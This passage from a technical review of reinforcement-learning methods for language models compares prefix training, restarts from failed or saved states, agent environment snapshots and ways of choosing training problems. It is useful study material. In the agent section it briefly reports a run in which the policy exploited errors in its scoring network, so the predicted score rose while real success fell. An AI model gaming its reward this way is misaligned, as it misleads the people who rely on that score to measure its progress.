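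Setlur and colleagues add that the KL term grows only with $\log R$ if finding a trace takes at most $R$ attempts. This holds when $\mu$ is the distribution of *all* correct responses, but the theorem's $\mu$ always produces one particular trace. The chance of producing that exact trace, which is thousands of tokens long, is far smaller than the chance of producing some correct answer, so the KL term may be much larger than $\log R$.

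The sharpest theoretical contrast with ordinary training uses a hidden string of $H$ zeros and ones, which works like the chain of 20 choices. After $M$ complete attempts from the beginning, its expected success rate is at most

$$\frac{M}{2^H} + \frac{1}{2^H - M},$$

which is about 0.1% for 1,000 attempts at a string of length 20. With the stored trace as a source of start states, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with $H$.

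But the stored trace is the hidden string, so a learner that copied it would solve the task at once. The result therefore shows the value of having a known solution. It doesn't show that prefixes work better than imitation. The algorithm in the proof also differs from the practical version of PrefixRL. Half the time, it takes the trace's next token and estimates how well that choice works out, whereas the practical version trains only on tokens the model chose.

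### Back-generalization

Setlur and colleagues trained models only on prefixed problems, with prefix lengths in a limited range, and then tested them with prefixes of every length, including none. Success rose first for lengths close to the training range, then for shorter prefixes, and finally for the original problem. They call this *back-generalization*. It is the most surprising result in the paper, and none of the theorems above explains it.

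When training used only very long prefixes, performance on the original problems took much longer to improve, although the gain was measurable by 800 steps. The effect was weaker when Llama practised on prefixes written by Qwen. When those prefixes were mostly long, even 800 steps did little for problems with short prefixes or none. The earlier version of POPE also warns that a prefix prevents transfer if it makes a problem too easy, so POPE looks for the shortest prefix that works.

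One possible explanation is *stitching*. The model learns to finish from a good intermediate state, so it succeeds whenever it later reaches that state on its own. With a tabular policy, practice on prefixes could help only in this way. But a language model will hardly ever reproduce thousands of tokens exactly, so for stitching to work, the model would have to reach states that are similar to the prefix but not identical.

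Qu and colleagues propose that this similarity arises because reasoning models often restate a problem, check earlier steps or go back and try again. When a model does this after reading a prefix, it writes text much like the early part of an unaided attempt, and training reinforces that text if the answer is right. To test the idea, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but did worse at pass@32 without them. This is good evidence that restating the early steps helps, although the new instruction may have changed the responses in other ways.

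Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching is only part of the explanation, because the model also changes how it begins problems it sees without a prefix. They trained on prefixes of a single solution to one hard problem and counted how often responses mentioned certain theorems. More than half the prefixes referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the continuations mentioned it. That share fell steadily during training, while a theorem of Dirichlet's, initially mentioned in fewer than 2% of responses, became more common. Responses to the problem without a prefix shifted in the same way.

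The model therefore did more than learn to imitate its prefix. The prefix made successes frequent enough for training to favor a different strategy over the one the prefix suggested. However, keywords are a crude measure of strategy, and Setlur and colleagues tracked them on only two problems.

They also tested whether the prefix has to come from the same problem. One problem is to find the smallest number of games that every team in a 30-team league can play, under certain conditions. Another is to determine when 300 people can form new friendships so that everyone has the same number of friends. Both are about networks in which every point has the same number of connections. A third problem, about projecting a sphere onto a plane, is unrelated to the friendship problem.

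When the model trained on the league problem with the friendship problem and its full solution in the prompt, its pass@4 on the league problem reached 63%, compared with 18% after ordinary training on the league problem alone. It also reached 60% on the friendship problem, which it had seen only as an example. With unrelated examples in the prompt, the model did about as well as it would have without them.

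The model does not seem to have memorised the friendship solution, although it was shown the text throughout training. The probability it gave to that text barely rose, and its own later solutions were worded differently. Setlur and colleagues suggest that related problems lead to similar internal activations, so a reward earned on one also changes behaviour on the other. The same sharing of parameters lets easy problems interfere with hard ones, but here the two problems call for similar reasoning.

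Three problems are too few to show how related a prefix has to be. They were also easier for the untrained model than the main text implies. The main text reports a pass@32 below 1% on all three, but the appendix lists pass@16 values of 6% to 12%.

### Finding the first correct solution

All these methods need a correct solution before training begins. For PrefixRL, finding one can take more attempts than training on the problem. With 128 prompts per update, eight responses per prompt and 400 updates, each problem and its three prefixed versions together get about 410 responses. If the model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, finding a correct solution takes about 2,000 responses on average. Each of those attempts takes less compute than a training attempt because it needs no gradient calculations, and a laboratory that has saved its old responses may already have some of the solutions.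 If the model cannot solve a problem at all, the search will never find a solution.

Another model can sometimes supply the traces. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's prefixes as from its own, and Qwen's took less computation to find because Qwen solved the problems more often. Llama's prefixes took more computation to find and helped Qwen less. Borrowed prefixes therefore seem most useful when they come from a stronger model, but then the weaker model is no longer improving by itself.

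A long search is also more likely to store a solution that reaches the right answer by luck despite faulty reasoning, and a prefix of that solution may mislead the model. The case of the abandoned theorem suggests that a model can recover from a poor suggestion, as long as some of its continuations still reach the right answer.

Qu and colleagues expect that some problems require knowledge the model doesn't have, so it couldn't use even a sound partial solution written by a human. For those problems, they think training may have to teach the content of the solution directly, even though imitation did damage in their own experiments.

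## Restarting from states the model reached itself

A failed solution can also supply a start state. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step six, the first five steps are sound, and the model can continue from them even if nobody has solved the problem yet. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so there are many failed solutions to draw from. Finding where the sound steps end is difficult because a verifier checks only the final answer.

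### Random and self-chosen restart points

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, compare two ways of choosing the restart point. In both, the model writes its solution as a series of at most 20 short steps, so a restart always falls between complete steps. Training on a problem then goes as follows:

1. The model writes solutions from the original problem until one is wrong.
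2. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step of the failed solution at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) instead tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for the number of the first faulty step.
3. The program keeps the steps before that one and discards the rest.
4. The model writes four continuations from there. Four complete solutions from the original problem make up a second group, which includes any correct ones from step 1.
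5. GRPO computes advantages separately for each group and leaves the kept steps out of the update.

CURE compares responses from up to five different starts against one shared average. Here the four continuations share a start, so any difference in their rewards comes from what the model wrote after the restart. If one of them succeeds, training reinforces only its new steps. Ordinary GRPO gives the same credit to every step of a successful solution, including steps that made no difference.

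Samanta and colleagues leave the failed solution out of both groups to keep the complete solutions independent of one another. But the only solution this rule discards is a failure, so on a problem with a success rate of 50%, about 62% of the complete solutions in the group would be correct on average.

### Why targeted resets could need fewer samples

Samanta and colleagues analyse the two methods as versions of conservative policy iteration. They call a state *improvable* if some action there has an advantage of at least $\tau$. Let $p$ be the chance that a state drawn at random from the policy's own attempts is improvable. One version resets to random states, and the other has a perfect test for improvable states and resets only to those. With $H$ steps per episode and a maximum reward of $R$ per step, the guarantees for one update are:

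| Resets | Samples needed | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| To random states | $N_0/(\tau^2 p^2)$ | $\tau^2 p^2/(8HR)$ |
| To improvable states only | $N_0/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 p/(16HR)$ |

$N_0$ contains the factors that both versions share. If one state in ten is improvable ($p = 0.1$), targeted resets need a hundredth as many samples. Their guaranteed gain is $1/(2p)$ times as large, or five times here, where the factor of two comes from the constants 8 and 16. It is therefore larger only when $p$ is below one half.

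Restarting from improvable states takes fewer samples because the signal is stronger. Suppose a better action adds 0.5 to the expected reward in one state out of ten and nothing elsewhere. The average gain is then 0.05 over random states and 0.5 over improvable ones. Since the noise is about the same in both cases, detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many samples.

If the policy changes only in improvable states, the shift in visited states that limits each step is $p$ times as large. The algorithm can then safely take a step $1/p$ times as large, which produces the larger gain.

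Samanta and colleagues also construct a one-step task in which random resets need about $1/p^2$ samples. With fewer, the estimated advantage is zero or negative at least 18% of the time, and the algorithm then has no valid update.

These guarantees cover a single update and assume a perfect test, which SRPO replaces with the model's own guess. The start states also still come from the policy's own attempts. In the chain of 20 choices, with a threshold of 1/4, only states 19 and 20 are improvable, and they make up about one in 3.5 million of the states that a random policy visits. A perfect test would identify them but would not help the policy reach them sooner. The analysis assumes that the tests take little compute and counts only the continuations that follow, which is reasonable when $p$ is 0.1 but not when $p$ is this small.

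### Results on reasoning and programming

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four of the benchmarks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Training | Olympiad mathematics | Commonsense | Materials science | Physics |
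|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 65.8% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| GRPO | 25.0 ± 1.5% | 66.1 ± 16.7% | 29.4 ± 5.7% | 26.9 ± 6.8% |
| RRPO | 25.7 ± 0.9% | 77.7 ± 2.3% | 37.5 ± 2.9% | 39.8 ± 13.0% |
| SRPO | 25.5 ± 1.2% | 80.6 ± 0.9% | 39.3 ± 2.6% | 45.5 ± 11.8% |

No method beat the untrained model on olympiad problems, the only kind used in training. The large gains came in other subjects. Samanta and colleagues interpret them as generalisation, but it is odd that practice in repairing mathematical reasoning would help with physics questions but not mathematics. A simpler change, such as giving answers in the required format more often, might explain part of the gains.

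Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO, which is a fair overall summary, but the two models gave opposite results. On the three subjects outside mathematics in the table, RRPO scored 8 to 13 points above GRPO with Qwen and 8 to 15 points below it with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RRPO's commonsense score with OLMo also varied widely across seeds, averaging 56.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so at least one of the three runs probably went badly wrong. SRPO varied less with OLMo. Its standard deviations on those subjects were at most 2 points, and it scored 2 to 12 points above GRPO.

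The clearest difference between random and self-chosen resets appeared in programming. Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and tested it on the same problems with unit tests they had held back. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO or RRPO and ended with a higher pass rate, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The experiment measures how fast the model learns a fixed set of problems, not whether it gets better at new ones.

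Both reset methods took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO to train for the same number of steps, because the model must finish a failed solution before it can start the continuations. If the two-to-threefold speed-up is measured in training steps, SRPO is only 1.3 to 2 times as fast as GRPO in elapsed time. Finding the error adds almost no time, since the model usually replies with just the number of the incorrect step.

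To check these replies, Samanta and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark the first error in each failed solution. About half of SRPO's restart points came at or before that error, leaving a clean prefix, while the rest came later and kept the mistake. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of the faulty ones. Differences between the problems may explain some of this gap, but success also fell steadily as restart points got further past the marked error. Locating errors more accurately would therefore probably help.

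Even so, most restarts gave no learning signal because all four continuations in the group had the same outcome, usually failure. This happened in 87.5% of groups at the first training step, when only 3.9% of continuations were correct, and in 65.6% at the eleventh and last step, when 12.5% were correct. Complete solutions from the original problem gave a signal more often, which may be why splitting the eight responses evenly between complete solutions and continuations did better on most benchmarks than using all eight as continuations.

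### Branching late in a failed solution

SRPO looks for the first error, which tends to be in the early or middle part of a solution. DEEP-GRPO, from Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, favours late positions because the model rarely reaches them from the prompt. It first samples eight responses to a problem. In each one that fails, it draws a restart point $t$ with probability proportional to

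$$r_t^{2}\;\sigma(w r_t + b),$$

where $r_t$ is the position as a fraction of the response's length. The first factor favours late positions. The second, a logistic curve $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, estimates the chance that at least one of eight continuations from there will succeed. The program keeps refitting $w$ and $b$ to the results of earlier restarts. It then samples eight continuations and compares them only with one another, as RRPO and SRPO do.

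The second factor is needed because recovery is harder from late positions. Guo and colleagues sampled continuations from 6,346 positions in 636 failed responses and found that recovery became less likely with depth. With their fitted slope of −2.6, and if recoveries are rare, the formula most often picks a point about three quarters of the way through a response. But depth only weakly predicts whether a particular position is recoverable. Given one recoverable position and one unrecoverable position, ranking them by depth is correct 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

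Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 responses per problem | 64.1% |
| GRPO, 64 responses per problem | 66.2% |
| DEEP-GRPO restarting close to the prompt | 65.5% |
| AttnRL, which branches where attention scores are high | 67.0% |
| DEEP-GRPO | 67.7% |

The third row is the most useful comparison for the effect of the start, because it uses the same algorithm with a setting that places nearly all restarts close to the beginning of the failed response. Moving them later raised accuracy by 2.2 points, or about 29 of the 1,319 test questions. But the result is sensitive to how strongly the formula favours depth. Replacing $r_t^2$ with $r_t$ or $r_t^3$ lowered accuracy to about 66.5%, below AttnRL.

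On five harder mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DEEP-GRPO averaged 54.0%, against 52.8% for AttnRL and 51.4% for a GRPO variant. DEEP-GRPO's lead over AttnRL comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it solved 14 of the 30 problems and AttnRL solved 12, while AttnRL averaged slightly higher on the other four benchmarks.

The pass@k results on GSM8K are stronger. GRPO fell behind the base model at 64 attempts, while DEEP-GRPO stayed ahead of it up to 128 attempts, where it scored 92.9% against 91.4%. DEEP-GRPO avoided the usual drop below the base model at large $k$, at least for a small model on fairly easy problems.

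For the same training time, eight continuations from one restart point also did better than four from each of two points. When successes are rare, a larger group is more likely to contain one. Branching from both correct and failed responses gave worse results than branching from failed ones alone, again for the same training time.

### Returning to an early idea

RRPO, SRPO and DEEP-GRPO all restart from a failure the model has just produced. In *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) save promising states to restart from later. They argue that a model often has a good idea early in training but makes a mistake carrying it out. The policy gradient then makes the whole attempt less likely, including the good idea. By the time the model is skilled enough to finish the solution, it has stopped trying that approach.

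The method uses PPO, whose second network estimates the expected reward from any partial response. For each response that starts from the original problem, the program saves the partial response with the highest estimate. If the response was wrong, it also saves the highest-rated part of a reference solution. The program keeps at most five states per problem, tends to choose those it has tried least, and deletes a state once the model succeeds from it. Training restarts from saved states increasingly often during the first pass through the data, and then at a constant rate. The best rate tested was 40%.

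On APPS+, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 31.7% with PPO to 35.2% with the full method. Saving only the model's own states still gave 34.2%, so the reference solutions were not essential. On the hardest category, however, the model's own states raised accuracy only from 5.0% to 5.7%, while using them together with the reference solutions gave 7.9%. This would make sense if the model rarely gets far enough on hard problems to produce a state worth saving.

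The predictions may also be a weak point. The network may rate a partial response highly even though it already contains an error. Its early predictions are so unreliable that the program waits for them to stabilise before saving anything. In a correct response, the highest prediction is likely to come near the end, where the model has little left to do.

The four methods differ a great deal in how many responses they need:

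| Method | Restart point | Responses per problem |
|---|---|---|
| RRPO | Random step in one failed solution | 4 complete, 4 continuations, 1 discarded failure |
| SRPO | Just before the first error the model names | As for RRPO, plus a very short reply |
| DEEP-GRPO | Late but probably recoverable point in each failed response | 8 complete, plus 8 continuations per failure |
| Retrospective Replay | Partial response with the highest predicted reward, possibly from much earlier in training | No extra responses, but needs a second network |

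DEEP-GRPO samples 40 responses per problem if half of them fail, and about 66 if nine in ten fail. Many of these are short because they restart late in a response, and DEEP-GRPO samples fewer as the model improves. SRPO uses an almost constant amount of compute, but it restarts from only one failure per problem.

These studies provide stronger evidence for choosing restart points carefully than for restarting in general. Random restarts had no consistent advantage over GRPO in Samanta and colleagues' experiments, and random cut points did not outperform DAPO on average in CURE's.

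### Restarting an agent from its written history

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which act in an environment over many turns, for instance by running commands or clicking on a web page. A standard test is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent gets household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The conversation text no longer determines the whole state. If the mug is in the microwave according to the text, it must also be there in the game before the agent can continue.

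*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) avoids this problem by training on single turns. The model reads the history of an episode up to some point and writes one action. A second network, trained on earlier episodes, then scores the action by predicting whether the task will succeed. No game has to run during this stage, so a restart requires only the stored text.

Normally these histories come from the agent's own episodes. Choudhury replaced half of them with histories from an expert, a larger model already trained for the game. This mixed reset distribution raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 134 unseen games from 73.9% to 82% and made it learn faster. Choudhury changed only the prompts, not the initial policy or the scoring network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the start states unusually well.

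The expert half provides states that a good policy would reach, and the other half keeps the agent practising in situations it actually gets into. Kakade and Langford's advice to mix in some of the original starts has a similar purpose. But the method needs an expert, and Choudhury did just as well without expert states by making a simpler change, adding a short instruction to the prompt during training. The instruction asked the model to think of possible strategies and try them out, and it raised success to 84%.

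Training on stored text also depends on the scoring network. In one of Choudhury's runs, success fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted score kept rising, because the policy had learned to exploit the network's errors.

### Saving the environment with the text

For the agent to finish its task, the program must also restore the environment. For a programming agent, this includes the files it has edited, the packages it has installed and any programs still running. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how some systems undo only the file edits, so a running program may still be using the edited version. Repeating every earlier action restores the full state, but takes longer the deeper the restart point lies.

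*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each attempt inside a small virtual machine and saves the machine's disk and the agent's text history after every turn. Each save stores only what changed on the disk, which makes saving this often practical. *Branching Policy Optimization* saves the environment only at a few high-entropy decision points.

When attempts fail, the agent's own model reads them along with feedback such as the names of the failed tests. It then picks a saved turn and writes a new first action for the continuation. In training, each task gets two complete attempts and three continuations from each. If at least one complete attempt succeeds, the continuations start without a suggested action. The results for Qwen3.8-27B on three sets of long software tasks were:

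| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three sets, so part of SPROUT's average lead of 13.9 points comes from avoiding that decline. Each SPROUT training step also took 39.5% less time because the continuations reused work from earlier attempts. On long tasks, this makes continuing from an earlier state faster than starting over, whereas Samanta and colleagues' resets slowed training on short programming problems.

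SPROUT changes the start states, but when both complete attempts fail, its continuations also benefit from information about the failed tests. GRPO never uses this information, and the training results don't show how much of the gain would remain without it.

### Explored states as targets

Exploration can also produce new tasks. In *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program takes random actions in an environment and records the observations it reaches, each of which becomes a target. The agent is given a target observation, starts from the environment's usual initial state and has to reach a state that matches the target. The reward is 1 for an exact match, so nobody has to write tasks or a separate verifier for each one.

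State2State therefore keeps the agent's starting position the same and widens the set of goals in its prompt. The agent practises in parts of the environment that ordinary tasks might never require it to visit. Lei and colleagues train on these goals for 80 steps and then on ordinary human-written tasks.

The tests used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science experiments in text. With Qwen3-4B, the method reached an average success rate of 92.0% on ALFWorld and 55.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 86.1% and 49.6% for training on ordinary tasks alone. Training on targets alone also helped in most cases, raising Qwen3-4B's success rate on ALFWorld from 33.5% to 44.9%. The exception was Qwen3-4B on ScienceWorld, where the score fell from 23.6% to 21.0% and the benefit appeared only after further training on ordinary tasks.

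The 80 extra steps of State2State training could account for some of the improvement. On ScienceWorld, the State2State model needed about 50 steps on ordinary tasks to reach a score that a model trained only on ordinary tasks reached at about 150, but its total is about 130 with the extra steps included. Lei and colleagues controlled for this better in a transfer test, where they trained models for the same number of steps on ScienceWorld before training them on ALFWorld. The model that started with State2State targets reached 89.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 86.9% for the one that started with ordinary ScienceWorld tasks.

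Lei and colleagues also compared two ways of finding targets on ScienceWorld. Targets from random exploration gave a final score of 55.50%, and targets from a strong language model, Qwen-Plus, gave 52.63%. Lei and colleagues suggest that the language model headed for states resembling the tasks people usually set, and so explored less of the environment. The difference is about 23 of 800 test tasks, and nearly all of it comes from the half of the test with the kinds of task used in training. On the other half, random exploration was ahead by only three tasks.

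The random explorer also had help from the environment, which supplied a list of valid actions, and from Lei and colleagues, who made it favour movement early in an episode and manipulation later. An agent typing random commands into ordinary software would mostly produce error messages. In Go-Explore's Atari experiments, a trained policy explored far better than random actions did. Random exploration seems to work best where most available actions are valid and a language model's usual choices would restrict the search.

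### Penalising repeated observations

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of visited states without resets or new goals. Agents often get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly trying to open something that won't open. Dupty and colleagues subtract one fortieth of the success reward whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode.

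If an episode has $L$ observations, of which $K$ are distinct, the agent receives $L-K$ penalties. For a given episode length, fewer penalties therefore mean more distinct observations. In ALFWorld, all impossible actions produce the same message, so the agent is penalized for every impossible action after the first in an episode, even if it tries a different one each time.

The best evidence comes from two PPO runs that differed only in the penalty. After 100 training steps, Dupty and colleagues tested both agents on 128 games in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones:

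| | Repeated observations, familiar rooms | Repeated observations, new rooms | Found the target object, familiar rooms | Found the target object, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.3% | 61.8% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Penalty | 37.0% | 36.6% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

Success also improved considerably, after the agent had begun to explore more widely during training. With longer training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 94.0% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on WebShop, compared with the published 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO, a stronger variant of GRPO. All of these episodes began from the ordinary starts, so a fixed start did not keep the agent in a narrow set of states.

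The penalty relies on exact text matching, which suits games with standard messages. On a web page with a clock or a changing advertisement, every observation would count as new, and the agent could loop without being penalized.

### What no snapshot can restore

Saved environments can restore only state inside the saved machine. SPROUT saves the disk but not the memory, so Liu and colleagues forbid background programs, which would be lost at a restart. That rules out tasks that require the agent to keep a server running between turns. *Returning to Development States* (2026) suggests that complete snapshots are most valuable for such tasks, where progress is stored in databases, services or installed packages. A lighter method may be enough for tasks whose progress is mostly in the code files.

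*Planarian* (2026) lets a language model return to saved points in video games after it loses, which raised its score fifteenfold in Mario and by 40% in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. But taking even a complete snapshot can shift the timing of frames and change what happens next. In a game that depends on split-second timing, two continuations from the same saved point may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, which adds noise to any comparison between them.

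Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes the agent made outside the machine. If an agent buys something from a real online shop and the program then restores an earlier snapshot, the order still stands but the agent has lost its record of it, and may well place the same order again. Repeating the earlier actions doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent that repeats sending an email sends it twice. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering training runs after a crash, guarantees a consistent restart only if the agent cannot change remote services.

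## Changing which problems the model is trained on

Resets change where an attempt at a problem begins. A laboratory can also change which problems the model trains on, either by changing how it selects from its existing problems or by adding new ones.

### Why problems of medium difficulty give the most signal

With rewards of 1 and 0, a problem with success rate $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is one half, falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and is zero at 0% or 100%. GRPO's advantages follow the same pattern. If a share $p$ of a group's responses is correct, the average size of an advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 for an even split and 0.6 when one response in ten is correct.

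Suppose a batch has ten problems, and the model either almost always solves or almost never solves eight of them. With eight responses per problem, the group-signal formula gives:

| Problems in the batch | Success rate | Reward variance | Chance of signal, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nearly solved | 99% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 1 medium | 50% | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 1 hard | 10% | 0.09 | 57.0% |
| 4 nearly hopeless | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

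On average, only 1.9 of the ten groups in a batch change the policy, and more than half of those come from the medium problem. The four nearly hopeless problems together produce one such group about every 31 batches.

High variance means that a problem can change the policy now, but it doesn't measure how useful that change would be. A problem the model solves half the time may only refine a skill it nearly has, while solving a problem it has always failed could teach it something new.

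### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* replaces zero-signal groups using *dynamic sampling*, which keeps drawing problems until every group in the batch carries a signal. In the example, filling a batch of ten requires sampling about 53 groups, or 420 responses instead of 80.

This only reweights the list, so that the chance of a problem appearing in the final batch becomes proportional to

$$\mathcal{D}(x)\,\big[1-p^G-(1-p)^G\big].$$

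The medium problem then makes up 52% of the batch, and the four nearly hopeless ones together make up 1.7%. Under ordinary GRPO, the shares are the same among the groups that change the policy, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have contributed nothing. Dynamic sampling therefore puts more signal into each update but doesn't by itself narrow the range of problems the model learns from.

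A filter that skips problems *before* sampling can narrow the list, because the model can't succeed on a problem it never attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, so a rule that dropped problems after eight failures would lose many that the model could learn. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, removes problems on which a strong teacher model earns no reward. This probably removes some problems with wrong answer keys, but it also removes problems that are too hard for the teacher.

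*Prompt replay* (2026) tests selection by variance more directly. It stores problems with success rates near one half and mixes them with fresh ones in later batches, without reusing the old responses. This produced far fewer zero-signal groups. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run but then levelled off, and the baseline caught up. This kind of selection seems to speed up learning from a list of problems without raising the model's final accuracy.

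### Learning from groups with identical rewards

Generating responses took about half the time of each training step in the experiments of Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*. Zero-signal groups made up between 30% and 99% of a batch, so discarding them wasted a lot of work. Their method, RL-ZVP, learns from these groups instead. It uses GRPO's ordinary advantages when a group is mixed. When all the rewards are equal, it gives token $t$ the advantage

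$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every response is correct,} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if every response is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where $H_t$ is the policy entropy at that position, $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. Take a response with three tokens whose entropies are 2, 0.5 and 0. If the whole group is correct, their advantages are +0.2, +0.05 and 0. If the whole group is wrong, they are 0, −0.15 and −0.2. The penalty falls mainly on tokens the model was sure of, and spares those where it was considering alternatives.

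Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 problems and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Responses sampled | Updates | Accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited responses | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% | 54.4% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| RL-ZVP | 541,000 | 1,056 | 55.1% | 69.2% |

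At first the model solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling had to draw about 50 times as many problems to fill a batch. GRPO made 1,056 updates with fewer total responses than dynamic sampling used for 32. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply during the first 200 updates but then recovered. Dynamic sampling did no better than GRPO here, even with more than five times as many responses. On a smaller model with easier problems, dynamic sampling beat GRPO by 1.8 points but used about 2.5 times as many responses.

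RL-ZVP's advantage over GRPO depends on $\alpha$. On three benchmarks with the smaller model, Le and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 49.9% at $\alpha=0.1$, 46.8% at 0.05 and 45.8% at 0.3. GRPO averaged 46.8%. Leaving out the all-wrong groups lowered accuracy by about two points, so training on the failures helped.

Penalizing failed responses can't help much on a problem the model almost never solves. Training shifts probability from the sampled failures to other responses, and if 99.9% of those are also failures, very little of it reaches a correct one. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO doesn't update the policy, but RL-ZVP keeps reinforcing the sampled solutions, which risks narrowing exploration. Entropy fell steadily with RL-ZVP. Its pass@8 was still higher than GRPO's, but Le and colleagues didn't test larger values of $k$, where narrowing usually appears.

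*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead raises the sampling temperature on the same problems, according to each problem's history, so that the next group of attempts is more likely to contain both successes and failures. Average accuracy and majority-vote accuracy both improved.

### Giving harder problems more attempts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, keep every problem in training and vary how many responses each one gets. They first measured how many responses were wasted in a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the first 70 or so updates, up to 95% of groups had no correct responses. The share of responses that contributed to the update never exceeded 60%, and it fell to about 20% by the end.

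For a problem with success rate $p$, the model must generate on average $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ responses to get both a success and a failure. That is 3 responses at a 50% success rate and about 100 at 1%. A fixed group size of eight is therefore larger than necessary for some problems and far too small for others.

Knapsack RL treats the number of responses in a batch as a fixed budget. The name comes from a classic puzzle about filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. For each batch, the program chooses the number of responses $N_i$ for each problem to maximise

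$$\sum_i \big[1-p_i^{N_i}-(1-p_i)^{N_i}\big]\; p_i(1-p_i)^2,$$

usually with at least 2 and at most 128 responses per problem. The bracket is the chance of a signal. The second factor estimates how much one update would raise the success rate. In a simple softmax with one correct and one wrong response, reinforcing the correct one raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$, and each unit of logit raises $p$ by about $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a success rate of one third.

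Suppose three problems with success rates of 99%, 50% and 10% share 24 responses. The best split gives them 2, 7 and 15 responses, respectively. Compared with giving each problem eight, this split raises the chance of a signal from the hard problem from 57% to 79% and lowers the chance for the medium one by less than a percentage point.

The true success rates are unknown, so the program uses those from the previous pass through the problems. A problem with a recorded success rate of 1% has so little estimated value that it would usually get only the minimum budget. Problems the model failed every time have no estimated value, but a separate rule gives them whatever budget is left over, so they can get more than problems it rarely solves. That remainder grows as the model learns to solve more of the problems. Some problems received as many as 93 responses.

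With the same total number of responses, Li and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 1.9 to 3.8 points on four models. The 2.7-point gain reported for Qwen3-4B-Instruct looks too high, because the benchmark scores in the same table imply a gain of about 0.6 points under the weighting that reproduces the other averages. When the budget was halved, the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was larger, at 5.7 points (from 39.8% to 45.5%). Equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal computation, since responses to hard problems may be longer.

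Knapsack RL only slightly reduced the number of unsolved problems. After training, GRPO still failed every time on 3,793 of the 17,917 training problems, and Knapsack RL on 3,596. The model had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once during training. About a fifth of the training problems remained unsolved despite more attempts from the same prompt, although Li and colleagues object to filtering because it removes problems the model might still learn to solve.

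### Writing new problems

All these methods work within a fixed list. *Beyond Pass@1*, whose runs with fresh problem variants kept entropy roughly level, has the model extend the list as it trains. *Beyond Pass@1* works in a loop:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. The program selects problems on which one to four of them are correct.
2. From each correct solution, the model writes eight new versions of the problem that should have the same answer.
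3. The model tries each new version eight times, and the program checks the results against the original answer.
4. A version earns a reward for the model as problem writer if between one and five of the eight attempts succeed.

The limits in step 4 exclude versions that give the answer away, are faulty, or are too hard. They also keep the new problems in the range where reward variance is high, so the difficulty rises with the model's ability.

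Each correct solution can lead to 64 further attempts, so runs compared over the same number of updates may use different amounts of computation. The loop also needs a correct solution to write from, so it can produce variations only on problems the model solves at least some of the time. Training on these variations helps with problems the model always fails only if the progress carries over.

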